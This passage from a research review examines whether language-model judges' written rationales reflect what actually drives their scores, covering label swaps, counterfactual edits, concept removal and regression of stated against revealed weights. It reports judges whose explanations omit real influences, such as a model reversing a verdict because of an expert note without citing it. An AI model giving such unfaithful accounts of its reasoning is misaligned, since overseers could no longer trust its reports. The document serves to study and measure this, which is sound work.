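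The results of Arcuschin and colleagues also suggest that brevity does not fully explain the omissions. All seven of their models wrote out their reasoning before deciding, so they had space to mention the attribute, yet each had at least one influence it did not mention. But most of these effects were between 2 and 6 points, far smaller than the shifts from date labels, and a small influence is easier to omit without any intent to mislead.

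### True, false and meaningless labels

Tapwal and colleagues asked whether labels change a judge's rationale even when its verdict stays the same. They used five small language models, with 7 to 9 billion parameters, as judges. In the main experiments, one language model wrote both summaries of each document, so the two differed only in wording. Two people checked 100 pairs, and one called 94 of them ties while the other called 92 ties.

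The judges saw each pair of summaries under five conditions. The first had no labels. The second attributed one summary to a language model and the other to older summarising software, and the third swapped those labels. The fourth used placebo labels, which were official-looking badges that carried no information. The fifth showed the swapped labels and corrected them after the verdict.

To measure label influence, Tapwal and colleagues compare verdicts with and without labels:

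$$A = \frac{m_{\text{label}}}{m_{\text{label}} + m_{\text{other}} + m_{\text{tie}}}$$

Each $m$ is the increase in one outcome's share when labels appear, or zero if that share falls. The outcomes are a win for the summary the label favours ($m_{\text{label}}$), a win for its rival ($m_{\text{other}}$) and a tie ($m_{\text{tie}}$). With an ordinary prompt, $A$ was 1.00 for every judge under the original labels and about 0 under the flipped ones. Tapwal and colleagues interpret the 1.00 as maximal anchoring on labels and the values near 0 as little movement towards misleading labels.

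The underlying counts suggest a different reading. The table shows how often each judge preferred summary 1.

| Judge | No labels | Original labels | Flipped labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 54% | 100% | 80% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 47% | 86% | 76% |
| Mistral 7B | 55% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 46% | 75% | 75% |
| Zephyr 7B | 51% | 100% | 100% |

The language-model label favours summary 1 in the second column and summary 2 in the third. If the judges were following it, the third column should fall below the first. Instead it rises for all five. The judges appear to drift towards one fixed answer whenever a label is present, and the formula scores that drift as 1 when the label happens to agree with it and as 0 when it does not. The difference between the last two columns is a better guide to what the labels' content did: 20 points for Gemma, 10 for Llama and nothing for the other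 three. (A later section deals with the effects of an item's position.)

The evidence about rationales is no firmer. For cases where the verdict stayed the same, Tapwal and colleagues turned each rationale into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and measured the distance between the versions with and without labels:

$$\delta = \frac{1 - \cos(x, y)}{2}$$

Drift is 0 for identical texts and 1 for opposite vectors. The reported averages of 0.75–0.81 correspond to cosines between −0.50 and −0.62. Texts on a shared topic normally have clearly positive cosines, and each pair of rationales here came from the same judge, discussed the same summaries and gave the same verdict. Changing the summaries' style instead of their labels produced drift of only 0.08–0.28 under the same definition. The label figures may come from a different calculation, and they are not good evidence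 that labels cause judges to rewrite their reasons.

A second measure is the share of rationales that lie closer to a description of the favoured label than to a description of the opposite one. The highest share was about 0.43, for Mistral, so even Mistral's rationales were more often closer to the opposite description. This measure therefore does not show that judges adapt their reasons to the label. In the most affected judges, placebo labels also gave shares similar to those for real labels.

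### Fixing the evidence before the verdict

Tapwal and colleagues also tested a remedy called Proof-Before-Preference. The judge first writes notes on accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency, quoting the passages that support each note, without giving a verdict. It can't change these notes later. It then scores both summaries from 0 to 5 on each criterion using only the notes. Finally, it adds up the scores and justifies the result by referring to them.

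After seeing the corrected labels, judges with an ordinary prompt changed their verdicts in 75–85% of cases. With the protocol, the figure was 5–22%.

Much of this stability consists of ties. Without labels, judges following the protocol called 82–94% of pairs a tie, which was usually the right answer here. The protocol did make the judges resist labels, since a simpler prompt that listed the four criteria also produced 71–84% ties without labels, but only 7–21% once flipped labels appeared. Because the summaries were nearly identical, this test cannot show whether the protocol would also make judges resist labels when one text is better, or whether it would then produce too many ties.

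The revision rate may also measure something besides the labels' influence. With the ordinary prompt, Mistral chose summary 1 in all 1,000 comparisons, whether the labels were original or flipped. Yet it changed 76% of its verdicts when the labels were corrected partway through. It may have been reacting to being corrected, as models often do when told they were misinformed.

The labels were still in the prompt while the judge chose its quotations, so they could affect which passages it picked. The protocol requires the final justification to refer only to the notes, so if a label did influence the verdict, the rationale would not be allowed to admit it.

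### Judges from 2026

The judge models used by Marioriyad and colleagues and by Tapwal and colleagues are now old. In October 2026, Lukassen and colleagues ran a standard set of bias tests on five newer models, including GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. They called an effect a bias only if the lower end of the 95% interval for the excess $E$ was above 5 points.

None of the five judges was biased by a claim that most people preferred the worse answer, or by a famous model's name attached to it, though the prompt did tell them not to favour particular names. Unexpectedly, attaching an invented citation to the better answer made judges less likely to prefer it. This is not clearly a fault. One citation had Nelson Mandela reflecting on a bird leaving its nest, and a careful reader might also trust an answer less for including it.

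Writing an explanation may help judges resist such claims, though the evidence is indirect. When told of a majority, Qwen3.8-27B, which explained its verdicts, changed 6 of every 100 verdicts beyond chance. Two typed decision models built on it, which give no explanations, changed 26 and 27. These models also differ from Qwen3.8-27B in training and in how they receive the question, so Lukassen and colleagues do not attribute the gap to the lack of explanations.

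They measure verdicts and probabilities, not rationales. In one published rationale, Claude Sonnet 5.5, acting as a judge, noted the claim that 90% of people preferred the other answer, wrote that popularity is not a measure of accuracy, and kept its choice. Simply counting rationales that mention the label would record this one as an admission of influence, although it is a denial, and the test results suggest that the denial was correct.

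Stronger cues still sway recent judges. Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded but Not Immune*, tested judges that can run code, query databases and search the web to check whether another AI system completed a task. They took each judge's majority verdict over three runs, then repeated the runs with a note saying that an expert had already reached the opposite conclusion. Claude Opus 4.7 reversed 38% of the verdicts it had gotten right without the note, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 reversed 11%. A confident expert's opinion is usually some evidence, so the note is less clearly irrelevant than a date, and adding it also corrected some mistakes.

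A checklist that made Sonnet 4.6 cite a specific observation for every requirement lowered its rate of harmful reversals only from 18% to 16%. The checklist is looser than Proof-Before-Preference because the judge did not have to finalize its notes before scoring, but the result suggests that citing evidence is not enough by itself. A one-line warning that earlier reviews might be unreliable lowered the rate to 5%, but it also reduced the share of wrong verdicts that the note corrected from 30% to 12%.

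Some rationales in this study admit the expert's influence, and others omit it. In one case, a judge confirmed that all 200 customer records had reached a database and wrote that the evidence strongly indicated success, but then wrongly failed the task, explaining, "I defer to the expert's judgment". In another, the task was to answer a question about films with links to sources, and the answer named a Wikipedia page in a footnote without giving its address. Without the note, the judge accepted this in all three runs. With the note, it failed the answer in all three, citing the missing address and a link to the simplified edition of Wikipedia but not mentioning the expert among its reasons.

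Brown and colleagues put open deference and unacknowledged reinterpretation in one category, over-trust, in which the judge finds the right evidence and then agrees with the note. Over-trust accounted for 67% of Sonnet's harmful reversals and 75% of Opus's, but these figures don't measure how often the rationale disclosed the note's influence.

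## Editing what a rationale cites and measuring the change in score

Swapping labels can show that something influenced a judge's score when it should not have. But most rationales cite factors that should matter, such as clear aims or a thin budget. An experimenter can check such a rationale by rewriting the aims or the budget, having the judge score the proposal again, and comparing the change in score with the importance the rationale gave that factor.

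### The simple counterfactual test

Pepa Atanasova and colleagues introduced the simplest version of this test in 2023. It inserts a word into the input and runs the model again. If the answer changes, the word contributed to the new answer, so a faithful explanation of that answer should mention it. The test counts how often the explanation leaves the word out.

*Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale* (Siegel, Heess and colleagues, 2025) gives two examples from Qwen2.5-72B, which had to decide whether a passage implied a hypothesis, contradicted it or did neither. In one, a teacher warned her students about their behaviour in a museum, and the hypothesis was that she wanted the class to enjoy a field trip. The model answered "neither". When the experimenters changed "enjoy" to "exultantly enjoy", it switched to "contradicts" with 97% probability, and its explanation quoted the new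 word.

In the other example, an older man swept the ground while someone entered a building, and the hypothesis was that the man was outdoors. The model gave "neither" a probability of 99.8%. After the word "greyish" was added to describe the building, the model gave "implies" 94%. It explained that sweeping the ground implies being outdoors and did not mention the building's colour, which few readers would think to ask about.

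Siegel and colleagues pointed out two flaws in this test in 2024. First, a model can pass it by repeating the whole input as its explanation, because that explanation will always contain the inserted word. Second, the test measures only whether the answer changed, so a word that moves an answer's probability from 49% to 51% counts as influential, while one that moves it from 1% to 49% does not.

### Comparing the size of an effect with its mention

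Their replacement, the correlational counterfactual test, measures whether explanations mention influential edits more often than harmless ones. For each edit $i$, the experimenter records the size of its effect, $I_i$, and whether the explanation mentions it, $M_i$ (1 or 0). The result is the correlation between the two:

$$r = \frac{\sum_i (I_i - \bar{I})(M_i - \bar{M})}{\sqrt{\sum_i (I_i - \bar{I})^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i (M_i - \bar{M})^2}}$$

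A value of 0 means that whether an explanation mentions an edit is unrelated to that edit's influence. Repeating the whole input no longer helps, because an explanation that mentions every edit does not distinguish between them.

Siegel and colleagues studied models that choose among classes, and measured an edit's effect by the total variation distance between the probabilities before ($P$) and after ($Q$):

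$$\text{TVD} = \frac{1}{2} \sum_y |P(y) - Q(y)|$$

This distance suits unordered classes but ignores the order of scores. Moving 0.3 of the probability from 7 to 8 gives the same distance as moving it from 7 to 1, although the expected score changes by 0.3 in the first case and 1.8 in the second. For a judge, the change in expected score is the more natural measure:

$$I_i = |E(x_i') - E(x)|$$

where $x$ is the original text and $x_i'$ the edited one. An evaluator can report both measures, since different distributions can have the same expected score.

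Suppose an experimenter makes four separate edits to the grant proposal, whose expected score is 7.1. The rationale mentions the aims and the budget.

| Edit | New expected score | Size of change | In the rationale? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make the aims vague | 5.6 | 1.5 | Yes |
| Correct the budget | 7.3 | 0.2 | Yes |
| Remove the university's name | 6.2 | 0.9 | No |
| Remove a stock phrase | 7.0 | 0.1 | No |

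The average change is 0.675. The four changes differ from it by 0.825, −0.475, 0.225 and −0.575, and the mentions differ from their own average by 0.5, 0.5, −0.5 and −0.5. Multiplying each pair and adding the products gives 0.35. Dividing by the square root of 1.2875, the sum of the squared differences in size, gives a correlation of about 0.31. (The squared differences for the mentions add up to 1.)

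A cruder measure, which checks only whether the printed digit changed, would give a different impression. If the digit changed only for the aims and the university, the rationale would have mentioned one of the two influential factors and one of the two others, so the correlation between a changed digit and a mention would be zero.

A more complete rationale can have a lower correlation. A rationale that mentioned only the aims would have scored 0.84, while one that mentioned the aims, the budget and the university, leaving out only the stock phrase, would have scored 0.59. Mentioning the budget lowers the correlation because the budget's effect was real but small. An auditor would probably prefer the rationale that scored 0.59, since it discloses the influence of the university's name, so it is worth reporting the correlation with a list of any large effects the rationale omits.

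Four edits are also far too few for a real test, because a rationale that mentioned two of the four factors at random would reach 0.31 or more a third of the time.

Random variation in the score also makes harmless edits look slightly influential, because an absolute change can't be negative. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues against treating a single run as definitive evidence of faithfulness. As with swapped labels, an experimenter should therefore repeat the unedited prompt to measure how much the score varies without an edit.

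### Larger models and longer explanations

When Llama 2 70B answered before explaining in the 2024 experiments, its correlation was 0.41 for deciding whether a passage implies a hypothesis, 0.17 for picking the sentence that violates common sense, and 0.08 for multiple-choice common-sense questions.

The multiple-choice explanations did best on the simple test, failing to mention only 24% of the influential words, compared with 29% and 70% on the other two tasks. But they tended to be long and to repeat much of the question, so they mentioned words that had no influence almost as often.

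The 2025 paper expands the 62-model study described earlier to 75 models, ranging from half a billion to 72 billion parameters. Larger models still had the advantage within each family. Siegel and colleagues also found that the correlation depends heavily on how much a model writes and on how many of the edits matter.

To show this, they treat a mention as a prediction that an edit changed the answer. The true positive rate, TPR, is the share of influential edits that the explanation mentions, and the false positive rate, FPR, is the share of harmless edits that it mentions. If there are $k$ influential edits for each harmless one, the correlation between a changed answer and a mention is

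$$\phi = \frac{\sqrt{k}\,(\text{TPR} - \text{FPR})}{\sqrt{(k\,\text{TPR} + \text{FPR})\,(k(1-\text{TPR}) + 1 - \text{FPR})}}$$

If a judge mentions 80% of influential edits and 20% of harmless ones, $\phi$ is 0.60 when half of the edits are influential. It falls to 0.30 when there are 20 harmless edits for each influential one, although the judge still mentions the same share of each kind. Two studies of the same judge could therefore report different values of $\phi$ only because one used a higher proportion of harmless edits.

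Their other measure, F-AUROC, avoids this problem. The experimenter asks for explanations of several lengths, plots TPR against FPR for each, and computes the area under the curve. An area of 0.5 means that mentioning a word carries no information about whether it was influential, and 1 is perfect. In the Qwen 2.5 family, larger models mentioned more of the influential words and fewer of the others. An experimenter could use the same method to compare a judge's one-sentence rationales fairly with page-long feedback.

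$\phi$ can be calculated from the printed answers alone. Across the settings tested, it accounted for 92% of the variation in the original correlational test, compared with 9% for the simple test. This makes $\phi$ useful when a model's token probabilities are unavailable, but the result comes from classification tasks, and small effects may not change a printed score.

The same quantity can be used to train models. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) inserts one factor at a time and trains the model to mention it in the explanation if and only if the decision changed. A model trained this way might do well on the kinds of insertion used in training without its other explanations becoming more faithful, so the test would need new kinds of edit.

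*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* points out that frontier models are more resistant to planted biases, so tests that deliberately bias a model produce fewer changed decisions to examine. The paper instead examines whether explanations help predict a model's behaviour, which a later section covers.

### Editing concepts instead of words

Rationales usually discuss broad concepts, such as an applicant's experience or the strength of a budget, rather than single adjectives, so *Walk the Talk?* edits whole concepts. A second language model lists the concepts in a question and rewrites the question to change or remove each one while keeping the rest the same. The model under test then answers every version many times.

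The effect of a concept $C$ is the average difference between the answers before and after the edit, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are:

$$CE(x, C) = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{x'} D_{KL}\big(P(Y \mid x') \,\|\, P(Y \mid x)\big)$$

Here $x'$ runs over the $n$ edited versions of question $x$. The effect implied by the explanations, $EE(x, C)$, is the share of explanations that present the concept as having influenced the answer. Faithfulness is the correlation between $CE$ and $EE$ over the concepts in a question. A question may have only a few concepts, so a statistical model pools information across questions. For a judge, the change in expected score could replace the divergence.

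The table gives the results on 30 questions designed to elicit social bias and 30 from medical licensing exams, with 90% credible intervals in brackets. The models answered each version of a question 50 times. All the questions were multiple-choice, so the models chose answers rather than giving scores.

| Model | Social bias questions | Medical questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.75 (0.42–1.00) | 0.50 (0.18–0.77) |
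| GPT-4o | 0.56 (0.24–0.86) | 0.34 (0.05–0.65) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.62 (0.28–0.91) | 0.30 (0.01–0.59) |

GPT-3.5 had the highest estimate in both sets, but the intervals overlap too much to rank the three models. The result is therefore not clear evidence against the trend towards greater faithfulness in larger models.

One medical question described a young woman who had collapsed at cheerleading practice and was refusing food and fluids. Her mental state on arrival had the largest effect on Claude's choice of treatment (0.32), but none of its explanations mentioned it. Nearly all of them mentioned her vital signs and her refusal of treatment, which had smaller effects (0.07 and 0.10).

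Another question described a rich man and a low-income man helping at a bake sale and asked who was generally incompetent. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o nearly always declined to choose, explaining that the men's actions were ambiguous. When the researchers removed the information about wealth, both models often chose the man who had asked for help with the measurements. The actions were just as ambiguous, so the mention of wealth must have contributed to the refusals. The researchers attribute this effect to safety training. The explanations gave neither wealth nor safety training as a reason for declining.

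The method assumes that one concept can change while the others stay fixed, and its inventors acknowledge that this assumption sometimes fails when concepts are correlated. It would often fail with grant proposals, where removing a famous university's name may leave a description of its laboratories that still identifies the university.

*A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* (2026) aims to reduce unfaithfulness by restricting which concepts can influence the decision, and uses this concept-level measure to evaluate the result.

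### Checking the tests themselves

A useful measure of faithfulness must score faithful explanations higher than unfaithful ones. This is hard to check because nobody knows which explanations are faithful. Zaman and Srivastava (2025) address this problem in *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics* by changing what a model treats as true.

They make two versions of a model, one edited to treat the singer Rihanna as a researcher and the other to treat her as a lawyer. Both versions should answer no when asked whether Rihanna is a singer, but for different reasons. "She is a researcher" is therefore a faithful explanation for the first version and an unfaithful one for the second. A faithfulness measure's diagnosticity is the proportion of such pairs in which it scores the faithful explanation higher. Ties count as half, so guessing would score 0.5.

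One study tested two small models, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma 2 9B, on four tasks with yes-or-no or multiple-choice answers. The best measure overall replaces a model's reasoning with filler and records how far the probability of its answer falls. It scored 0.83 and 0.89 on fact-checking, but only 0.68 and 0.59 on questions that needed several steps. A measure of whether explanations helped another model predict the answer stayed at about 0.5 throughout.

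The most relevant result for judges is that, in 12 of 16 comparisons with Qwen, measures that used the change in probability did better than measures that recorded only whether the answer changed. For the filler test on fact-checking, the figures were 0.83 and 0.50, respectively. This supports using the expected score instead of the printed digit.

The editing did not always work. On the analogy task, the edited models assigned a higher probability to the supposedly faithful explanation than to the other in fewer than half of the pairs, so Zaman and Srivastava consider those results unreliable.

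Their method cannot assess tests that edit the input, because the model must write a new explanation after each edit, which makes the prepared pair useless. It also cannot assess correlations over a whole dataset, because it needs a mark for each explanation. The hidden preferences that Arcuschin and colleagues planted in Gemma come closer to a check on input editing, though those experiments involved accept-or-reject decisions.

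### Removing the reasons for a risk score

Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues (2026) tested explanations of actual scores in *Necessary or Sufficient?*. They built 100 prompts, each combining an ordinary request with three or four risky passages, such as profanity, a request for illegal advice or a jailbreak (an attempt to get round a model's safety rules). Eight models from the Claude, GPT and Gemini families rated each prompt's risk from 1 to 5 and named the three factors that had most influenced the rating.

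The researchers then deleted the passage for one factor $f$ and asked again, three times. The factor's necessity is the share of replies in which the score changed. They also kept only that passage and the ordinary request, and defined the factor's sufficiency as the share of replies that gave the original score:

$$PN(f) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} \mathbb{1}\big[M(x_{-f}) \neq y\big], \qquad PS(f) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} \mathbb{1}\big[M(x_{+f}) = y\big]$$

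Here $y$ is the original score, $M$ is the model, $x_{-f}$ is the prompt without the factor, $x_{+f}$ is the prompt with that factor alone, and $n$ is the number of valid replies.

The order in which models listed their three factors had an average rank correlation of 0.43 with necessity and 0.58 with sufficiency. In 26% of responses, a factor the model had not named was more necessary than the weakest one it had named. That rate is substantial because the prompts contained so few risky passages that a model naming three could have left out one at most.

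In a second task, the models chose one of 13 financial advisers for a client with 18 recorded features, and the equivalent figure was 58%. This figure is probably too high, because each necessity value came from at most three replies and is therefore noisy. Even when a model has named the right three features, the highest value among the other 15 will often exceed the lowest among those three.

The models cited jailbreak attempts most often, but harmful requests and requests for illegal advice affected the risk score more. A reader relying only on the explanations would have misjudged what drove the ratings.

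On the risk task, Claude Sonnet 5's order agreed fairly well with the measured effects (0.60 on average), while Claude Haiku 4.5's hardly did (0.07). The share of GPT-5.4's responses that omitted a more sufficient factor fell from 25% to 3% when its reasoning effort was raised from none to high.

In one control, Pawar and colleagues replaced a risky passage with a different wording of the same risk, which ideally should not have affected the score. The score still changed about 31% of the time, whichever of the three named factors they reworded, compared with 71% when they replaced the top factor with contrasting content. Wording may therefore account for a good part of the effect in all the necessity figures. Necessity also counts a one-point change the same as a three-point change, while the expected score would distinguish them.

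The models picked factors from a fixed list because they named factors much less consistently in their own words. The study therefore tested ranked lists of factors, and written rationales may be more or less faithful than those lists.

### Essays, papers and résumés

Essay marking produces both scores and written feedback. In *Beyond Agreement*, Wang, Hu and Zhao (2024) edited essays by learners of English in eight ways, based on what examiners' marking schemes reward. They compared GPT-4 Turbo with BERT, a much smaller language model that they had trained on human marks and that writes no feedback. BERT sorts essays into low, medium and high, so they computed an expected score by counting these as 1, 3 and 5.

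The first two columns of figures below give the average change in score, on a 1–5 scale, for TOEFL essays. The last column gives the share of essay pairs in which three annotators could detect the edit by comparing GPT-4 Turbo's feedback on the original and edited versions, without seeing either essay. Those pairs come from a separate set of school essays.

| Edit | GPT-4 Turbo | BERT | Edit detectable from feedback |
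|---|---|---|---|
| Correct all errors | +0.92 | +1.03 | 72% |
| Misspell words | −0.80 | −0.92 | 68% |
| Break subject–verb agreement | −0.35 | −0.22 | 48% |
| Swap words around | −0.80 | −1.26 | 80% |
| Make the language more complex | +0.66 | +0.42 | 100% |
| Make the language simpler | −0.24 | −0.69 | 32% |
| Shuffle sentences within paragraphs | −0.24 | −0.01 | 40% |
| Shuffle sentences across the essay | −0.29 | −0.01 | 20% |

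BERT agreed with human markers on these exam essays much better than GPT-4 Turbo did (a kappa of 0.74 against 0.38), yet shuffling the essays' sentences hardly changed BERT's scores. A model can evidently agree with people without responding to what they value.

GPT-4 Turbo gave shuffled essays lower scores, but its feedback usually did not reveal the shuffling. Wang and colleagues suggest that many of the school essays were poorly organised to begin with, so the feedback criticised their organisation both before and after shuffling. Such feedback identifies the right quality and may be sincere, but it does not show that the organisation got worse or that this lowered the score.

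The detection rates are based on only about 25 pairs for each edit. The prompt asked for comments on organisation, language and conventions, so a model that described the essay carefully would reveal many edits even if those edits had not affected its score.

A change in score is informative only if the edit changed one thing. Wang and colleagues' more complex versions changed a good deal. One pupil's "wanna save up" became a plan to "accumulate sufficient capital", which alters the tone and some of the meaning as well as the vocabulary. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026) sets stricter rules for its edits, which make scientific sentences claim more than their evidence supports. The editing model must alter exactly one aspect of the claim, keep every fact and the style the same, and stay close to the original length. Otherwise, added length rather than the exaggeration might change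 the judge's score.

Edits to whole documents are harder to control. *Automatic Reviewers Fail to Detect Faulty Reasoning in Research Papers* (2025) planted flaws in the logic of research papers and found that automatic reviewers missed them. Human annotators judged 88% of the edits to the research logic correct and 91% plausible. But they disagreed on 40% of the edits to conclusions, in part because it was unclear whether inserting a word like "significant" made a statistical claim. If a reviewer's rating doesn't change after such an edit, the edit may not have introduced a flaw.

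Edits are cleanest in résumé scoring, because a name or a single demographic detail is easy to replace. *Fast, Cheap, and Fair?* (2026) inserts one such detail into a résumé, rescores it, and recalculates the candidate's rank while holding everyone else's score fixed. Repeated runs show how much scores vary without any edit. Rank is useful to record because a change of a tenth of a point may drop a candidate several places in a close field.

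*Bias in the Tails* (2026) found that changing only the name changed some candidates' scores a lot, even when different groups had similar averages. A correlational test should therefore use the change for each candidate, not the group average. To test rationales with an audit like this, an experimenter would also record whether the rationale mentions the name. The same study found that the tone of a model's summary of a résumé could sway the score, even when the scoring model also had the full résumé.

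### "This would be an 8 if…"

Some explanations are counterfactuals, as when a judge writes that the grant proposal would be an 8 if its budget were justified. Such a claim is easier to test than an ordinary reason because it predicts a score. The experimenter makes the change and has the judge score the proposal again. In the example, correcting the budget raised the expected score from 7.1 to 7.3, a gain of 0.2 where the explanation predicted 0.9.

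A useful counterfactual must be valid, meaning that the change produces the predicted result, and should be minimal, meaning that no smaller change would. If a judge rewrote a proposal's aims, budget and methods and it then scored 8 as predicted, the counterfactual would be valid, but the applicant wouldn't know which revision had changed the score.

Models seem to have difficulty proposing changes that would alter their own predictions without being larger than necessary. *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (2025) asked models for changes that would alter their predictions, such as a lower blood pressure that would have moved a patient into the low-risk group. Frontier models nearly always succeeded when the size of the change was unrestricted, but they changed far more than they needed to. When asked for the smallest change that would work, they usually proposed one that left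 the prediction the same.

*Mind the Gap* also found that the counterfactuals models wrote did not always change the models' predictions. It used three classification tasks and models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. The explanations it tested largely agreed with human judgment, so they would have looked reasonable to a reader.

The conversation context can affect how faithful a model's counterfactuals are. In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026), keeping the original prediction in the dialogue while the model wrote its edit gave the most faithful counterfactuals in 12 of 20 settings. Guiding the edit with a rationale produced smaller and more humanlike changes, but these were not always the most faithful.

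The result can also depend on whether the model sees the earlier exchange when it judges the edited text. *Can LLMs Explain Themselves Counterfactually?* (2025) reports validity with and without that exchange. Including the exchange lowered validity from 84% to 32% for one Mistral model on one task, and raised it from 37% to 85% for another Mistral model on a different task. A model that can see it predicted an 8 may repeat that score. A revised proposal would normally arrive without that history, so the experimenter should score it in a new conversation.

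These studies mostly used classification tasks, where a counterfactual either changes the answer or doesn't. When the output is a score, the experimenter can also measure how far it falls short of what the judge predicted. If the prediction was 8, a judge that gave 7.9 did much better than one that gave 7.3.

### True reasons that would not change the outcome

Arunkumar's study of denied requests, the source of the earlier example of the family with too many assets and a suitable home, shows when an accurate reason is poor advice. In the study, 20 models explain the decisions of seven rule systems, including rules for food assistance, student aid and access to computer systems, rather than their own scores. A program can compute every reason for a denial and check whether changing the facts an explanation cites could reverse the denial.

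An explanation gives the applicant a way forward, or recourse, only if it cites at least one changeable fact from every independent reason for the denial. In six of the seven systems, at least 95% of denials with two or more reasons had no single correct reason that met this condition. The exception was a system whose reasons all shared a fact, so changing it could remove them all.

When a denial had several reasons, the frontier models' explanations offered recourse in 92–99% of cases, compared with 23–70% for open models with 8 to 21 billion parameters. The frontier models' average fell to 84% when there were four or more independent reasons. Asking for every rule behind the denial helped all the open models that had much room to improve.

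These figures come from a lenient test, which counts any change to the cited facts that would work, whether or not the explanation suggests it. Arunkumar also asked three of the smaller models what the person should change, and applied their advice exactly as written. Between 81% and 86% of the explanations proposed a usable change, but only 17–21% of them led to approval.

How well language models identified unhelpful explanations depended on the question they were asked. Three judges asked whether the stated reasons were correct gave 84–89% of explanations a 4 or 5 out of 5, and their ratings barely distinguished helpful explanations from unhelpful ones. When the question was whether changing the cited facts would get the request approved, GPT-6 Luna rated a helpful explanation higher than an unhelpful one about 97% of the time.

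Independent reasons are also a problem for every test that edits one thing at a time. If the family sells its home but keeps its assets, or the reverse, it is still refused, so single edits would suggest that neither fact mattered. Siegel and colleagues acknowledge the same weakness in their word-insertion tests. The same could happen with a judge's score. Suppose correcting the budget raises the grant proposal's score from 7.1 to 7.3, strengthening the methods raises it to 7.2, and doing both raises it to 8.2. Correcting the budget then adds 0.2 while the methods are weak and 1.0 once they are strong. A rationale that called the budget a serious weakness would look exaggerated after the first edit and fair after the combined one, so an experimenter who finds a small effect should try editing the cited factors in pairs before deciding that the rationale is wrong.

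## The weights a model states and the weights its scores reveal

The edits in the previous section test a rationale one item at a time. But a model may also describe its general policy, for example by telling applicants that a proposal's aims make up half of its score. To check a claim like this, an experimenter needs scores for many items that differ in several ways at once. A regression on those scores estimates how much each factor contributed, and the experimenter can compare these revealed weights with the stated ones.

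### Estimating the weights

Psychologists devised the method, which they call policy capturing, for human judges. As *Information acquisition and cognitive processes during strategic decision-making* describes it, people judge a series of invented cases whose attributes, or cues, vary, and the researcher regresses their judgments on the cues. When people choose between options instead of rating each one, researchers usually call the design a conjoint experiment.

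The standard model treats a judgment as a weighted sum. It comes from the "lens model" of the psychologist Egon Brunswik, in which people judge something they cannot observe directly, such as an illness, from cues that they can. According to *Determinants of linear judgment*, a series of papers in 1964 gave the approach an important impetus by showing how to capture judgments statistically. For a case with cues $X_1, \dots, X_k$, the judgment is

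$$Y = \beta_0 + \sum_{j=1}^{k} \beta_j X_j + \varepsilon$$

where $\beta_j$ is the weight of cue $j$, $\beta_0$ is a constant and $\varepsilon$ is whatever the cues do not explain.

Suppose an experimenter writes eight versions of each of many grant proposals, covering every combination of clear or vague aims, a sound or thin budget, and a famous or little-known university. Each feature then appears equally often with every combination of the others, so its coefficient is the average expected score with the feature minus the average without it. If the differences are 0.9 points for the aims, 0.2 for the budget and 0.9 for the institution, dividing each by their total of 2.0 gives the revealed weights in the table.

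| Factor | Stated weight | Revealed weight | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aims | 50 | 45 | 5 |
| Budget | 40 | 10 | 30 |
| Institution | 10 | 45 | 35 |

To find how much of the total weight the judge misplaced, add up the differences and halve the result, because every point missing from one factor turns up in another:

$$D = \frac{1}{2} \sum_j |s_j - w_j|$$

Here $s_j$ is the stated weight and $w_j$ the revealed weight. The result is 35 points out of 100, most of which the judge attributed to the budget when its scores actually gave that weight to the university's name.

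The gap can look larger or smaller depending on the measure. The correlation between the two lists of weights is −0.28, but their cosine similarity is 0.74. Cosine similarity tends to be high when all the weights are positive, so a high value may not mean the lists agree.

Hoffmann, Jouffroy and colleagues at the freelance marketplace Malt applied the method to real scores in *Evaluating LLM Behavior in Hiring* (2026). They created 10,800 profiles of software developers, covering every combination of skills, experience, daily rate, reputation and several other attributes, and paired each one with 16 project descriptions. Gemini 2.0 Flash rated each pair three times on a ten-point scale. Too little experience lowered the score by 2.25 points, no track record on the platform by 1.2, and skills distant from the project's by 0.7. On average, a woman's name or an Arabic name changed the score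 by 0.002 points or less.

A weighted sum accounted for 90% of the variation in these scores, and a more flexible method that can also represent interactions between attributes accounted for 93%. In *Judgement analysis of case severity and future risk of disability*, weighted sums accounted for an average of 78% of the variation in family doctors' ratings of how severe a patient's back pain was, and 71% of the variation in their ratings of the risk of future disability. The tasks are too different for a close comparison, but weights seem to describe at least one language model about as well as they describe people.

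A weighted sum can fit a model's scores well even if the model does not compute one. *Do physician outcome judgments and judgment biases contribute to inappropriate use* notes that a regression indicates which cues affected a doctor's judgment, but not necessarily what the doctor was thinking. *JudgeProfile* (2026) gives a similar warning about weights fitted to language models' own criterion scores, which the next section discusses. Revealed weights can therefore contradict a claim about which factors move the score, but not a claim about the steps the model took.

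Gemini also justified each score in up to two sentences, and some of these justifications fit the weights. For example, the model gave lower scores to developers who charged less than the client had offered, and it wrote in one justification that a low rate "may indicate limited experience". Hoffmann and colleagues used such remarks to interpret the weights, but did not measure how often the justifications and the weights agreed.

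### How well people know their own weights

It is natural to compare models' explanations with people's accounts of their own choices, but psychologists disagree about how accurate people's accounts are. In an influential paper, Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson proposed that people are largely unaware of what determines their choices and mostly infer their explanations afterwards.

Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, found more self-knowledge than this view suggests. Participants made 100 choices between two homes or two films, each described by nine attributes, and then reported how much weight they had given each attribute. The correlation between the weights people reported and the weights fitted to their choices averaged 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies of homes, and 0.57 in a study of films. Other people, who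 saw all of a participant's choices and were paid for accuracy, were worse at estimating that participant's weights. So the participants seem to have known something they could not have inferred from their choices alone.

About half of the people choosing homes relied on a single attribute, so naming that attribute was enough to give them a correlation close to 1. Excluding these people, the averages for homes were 0.75 and 0.82.

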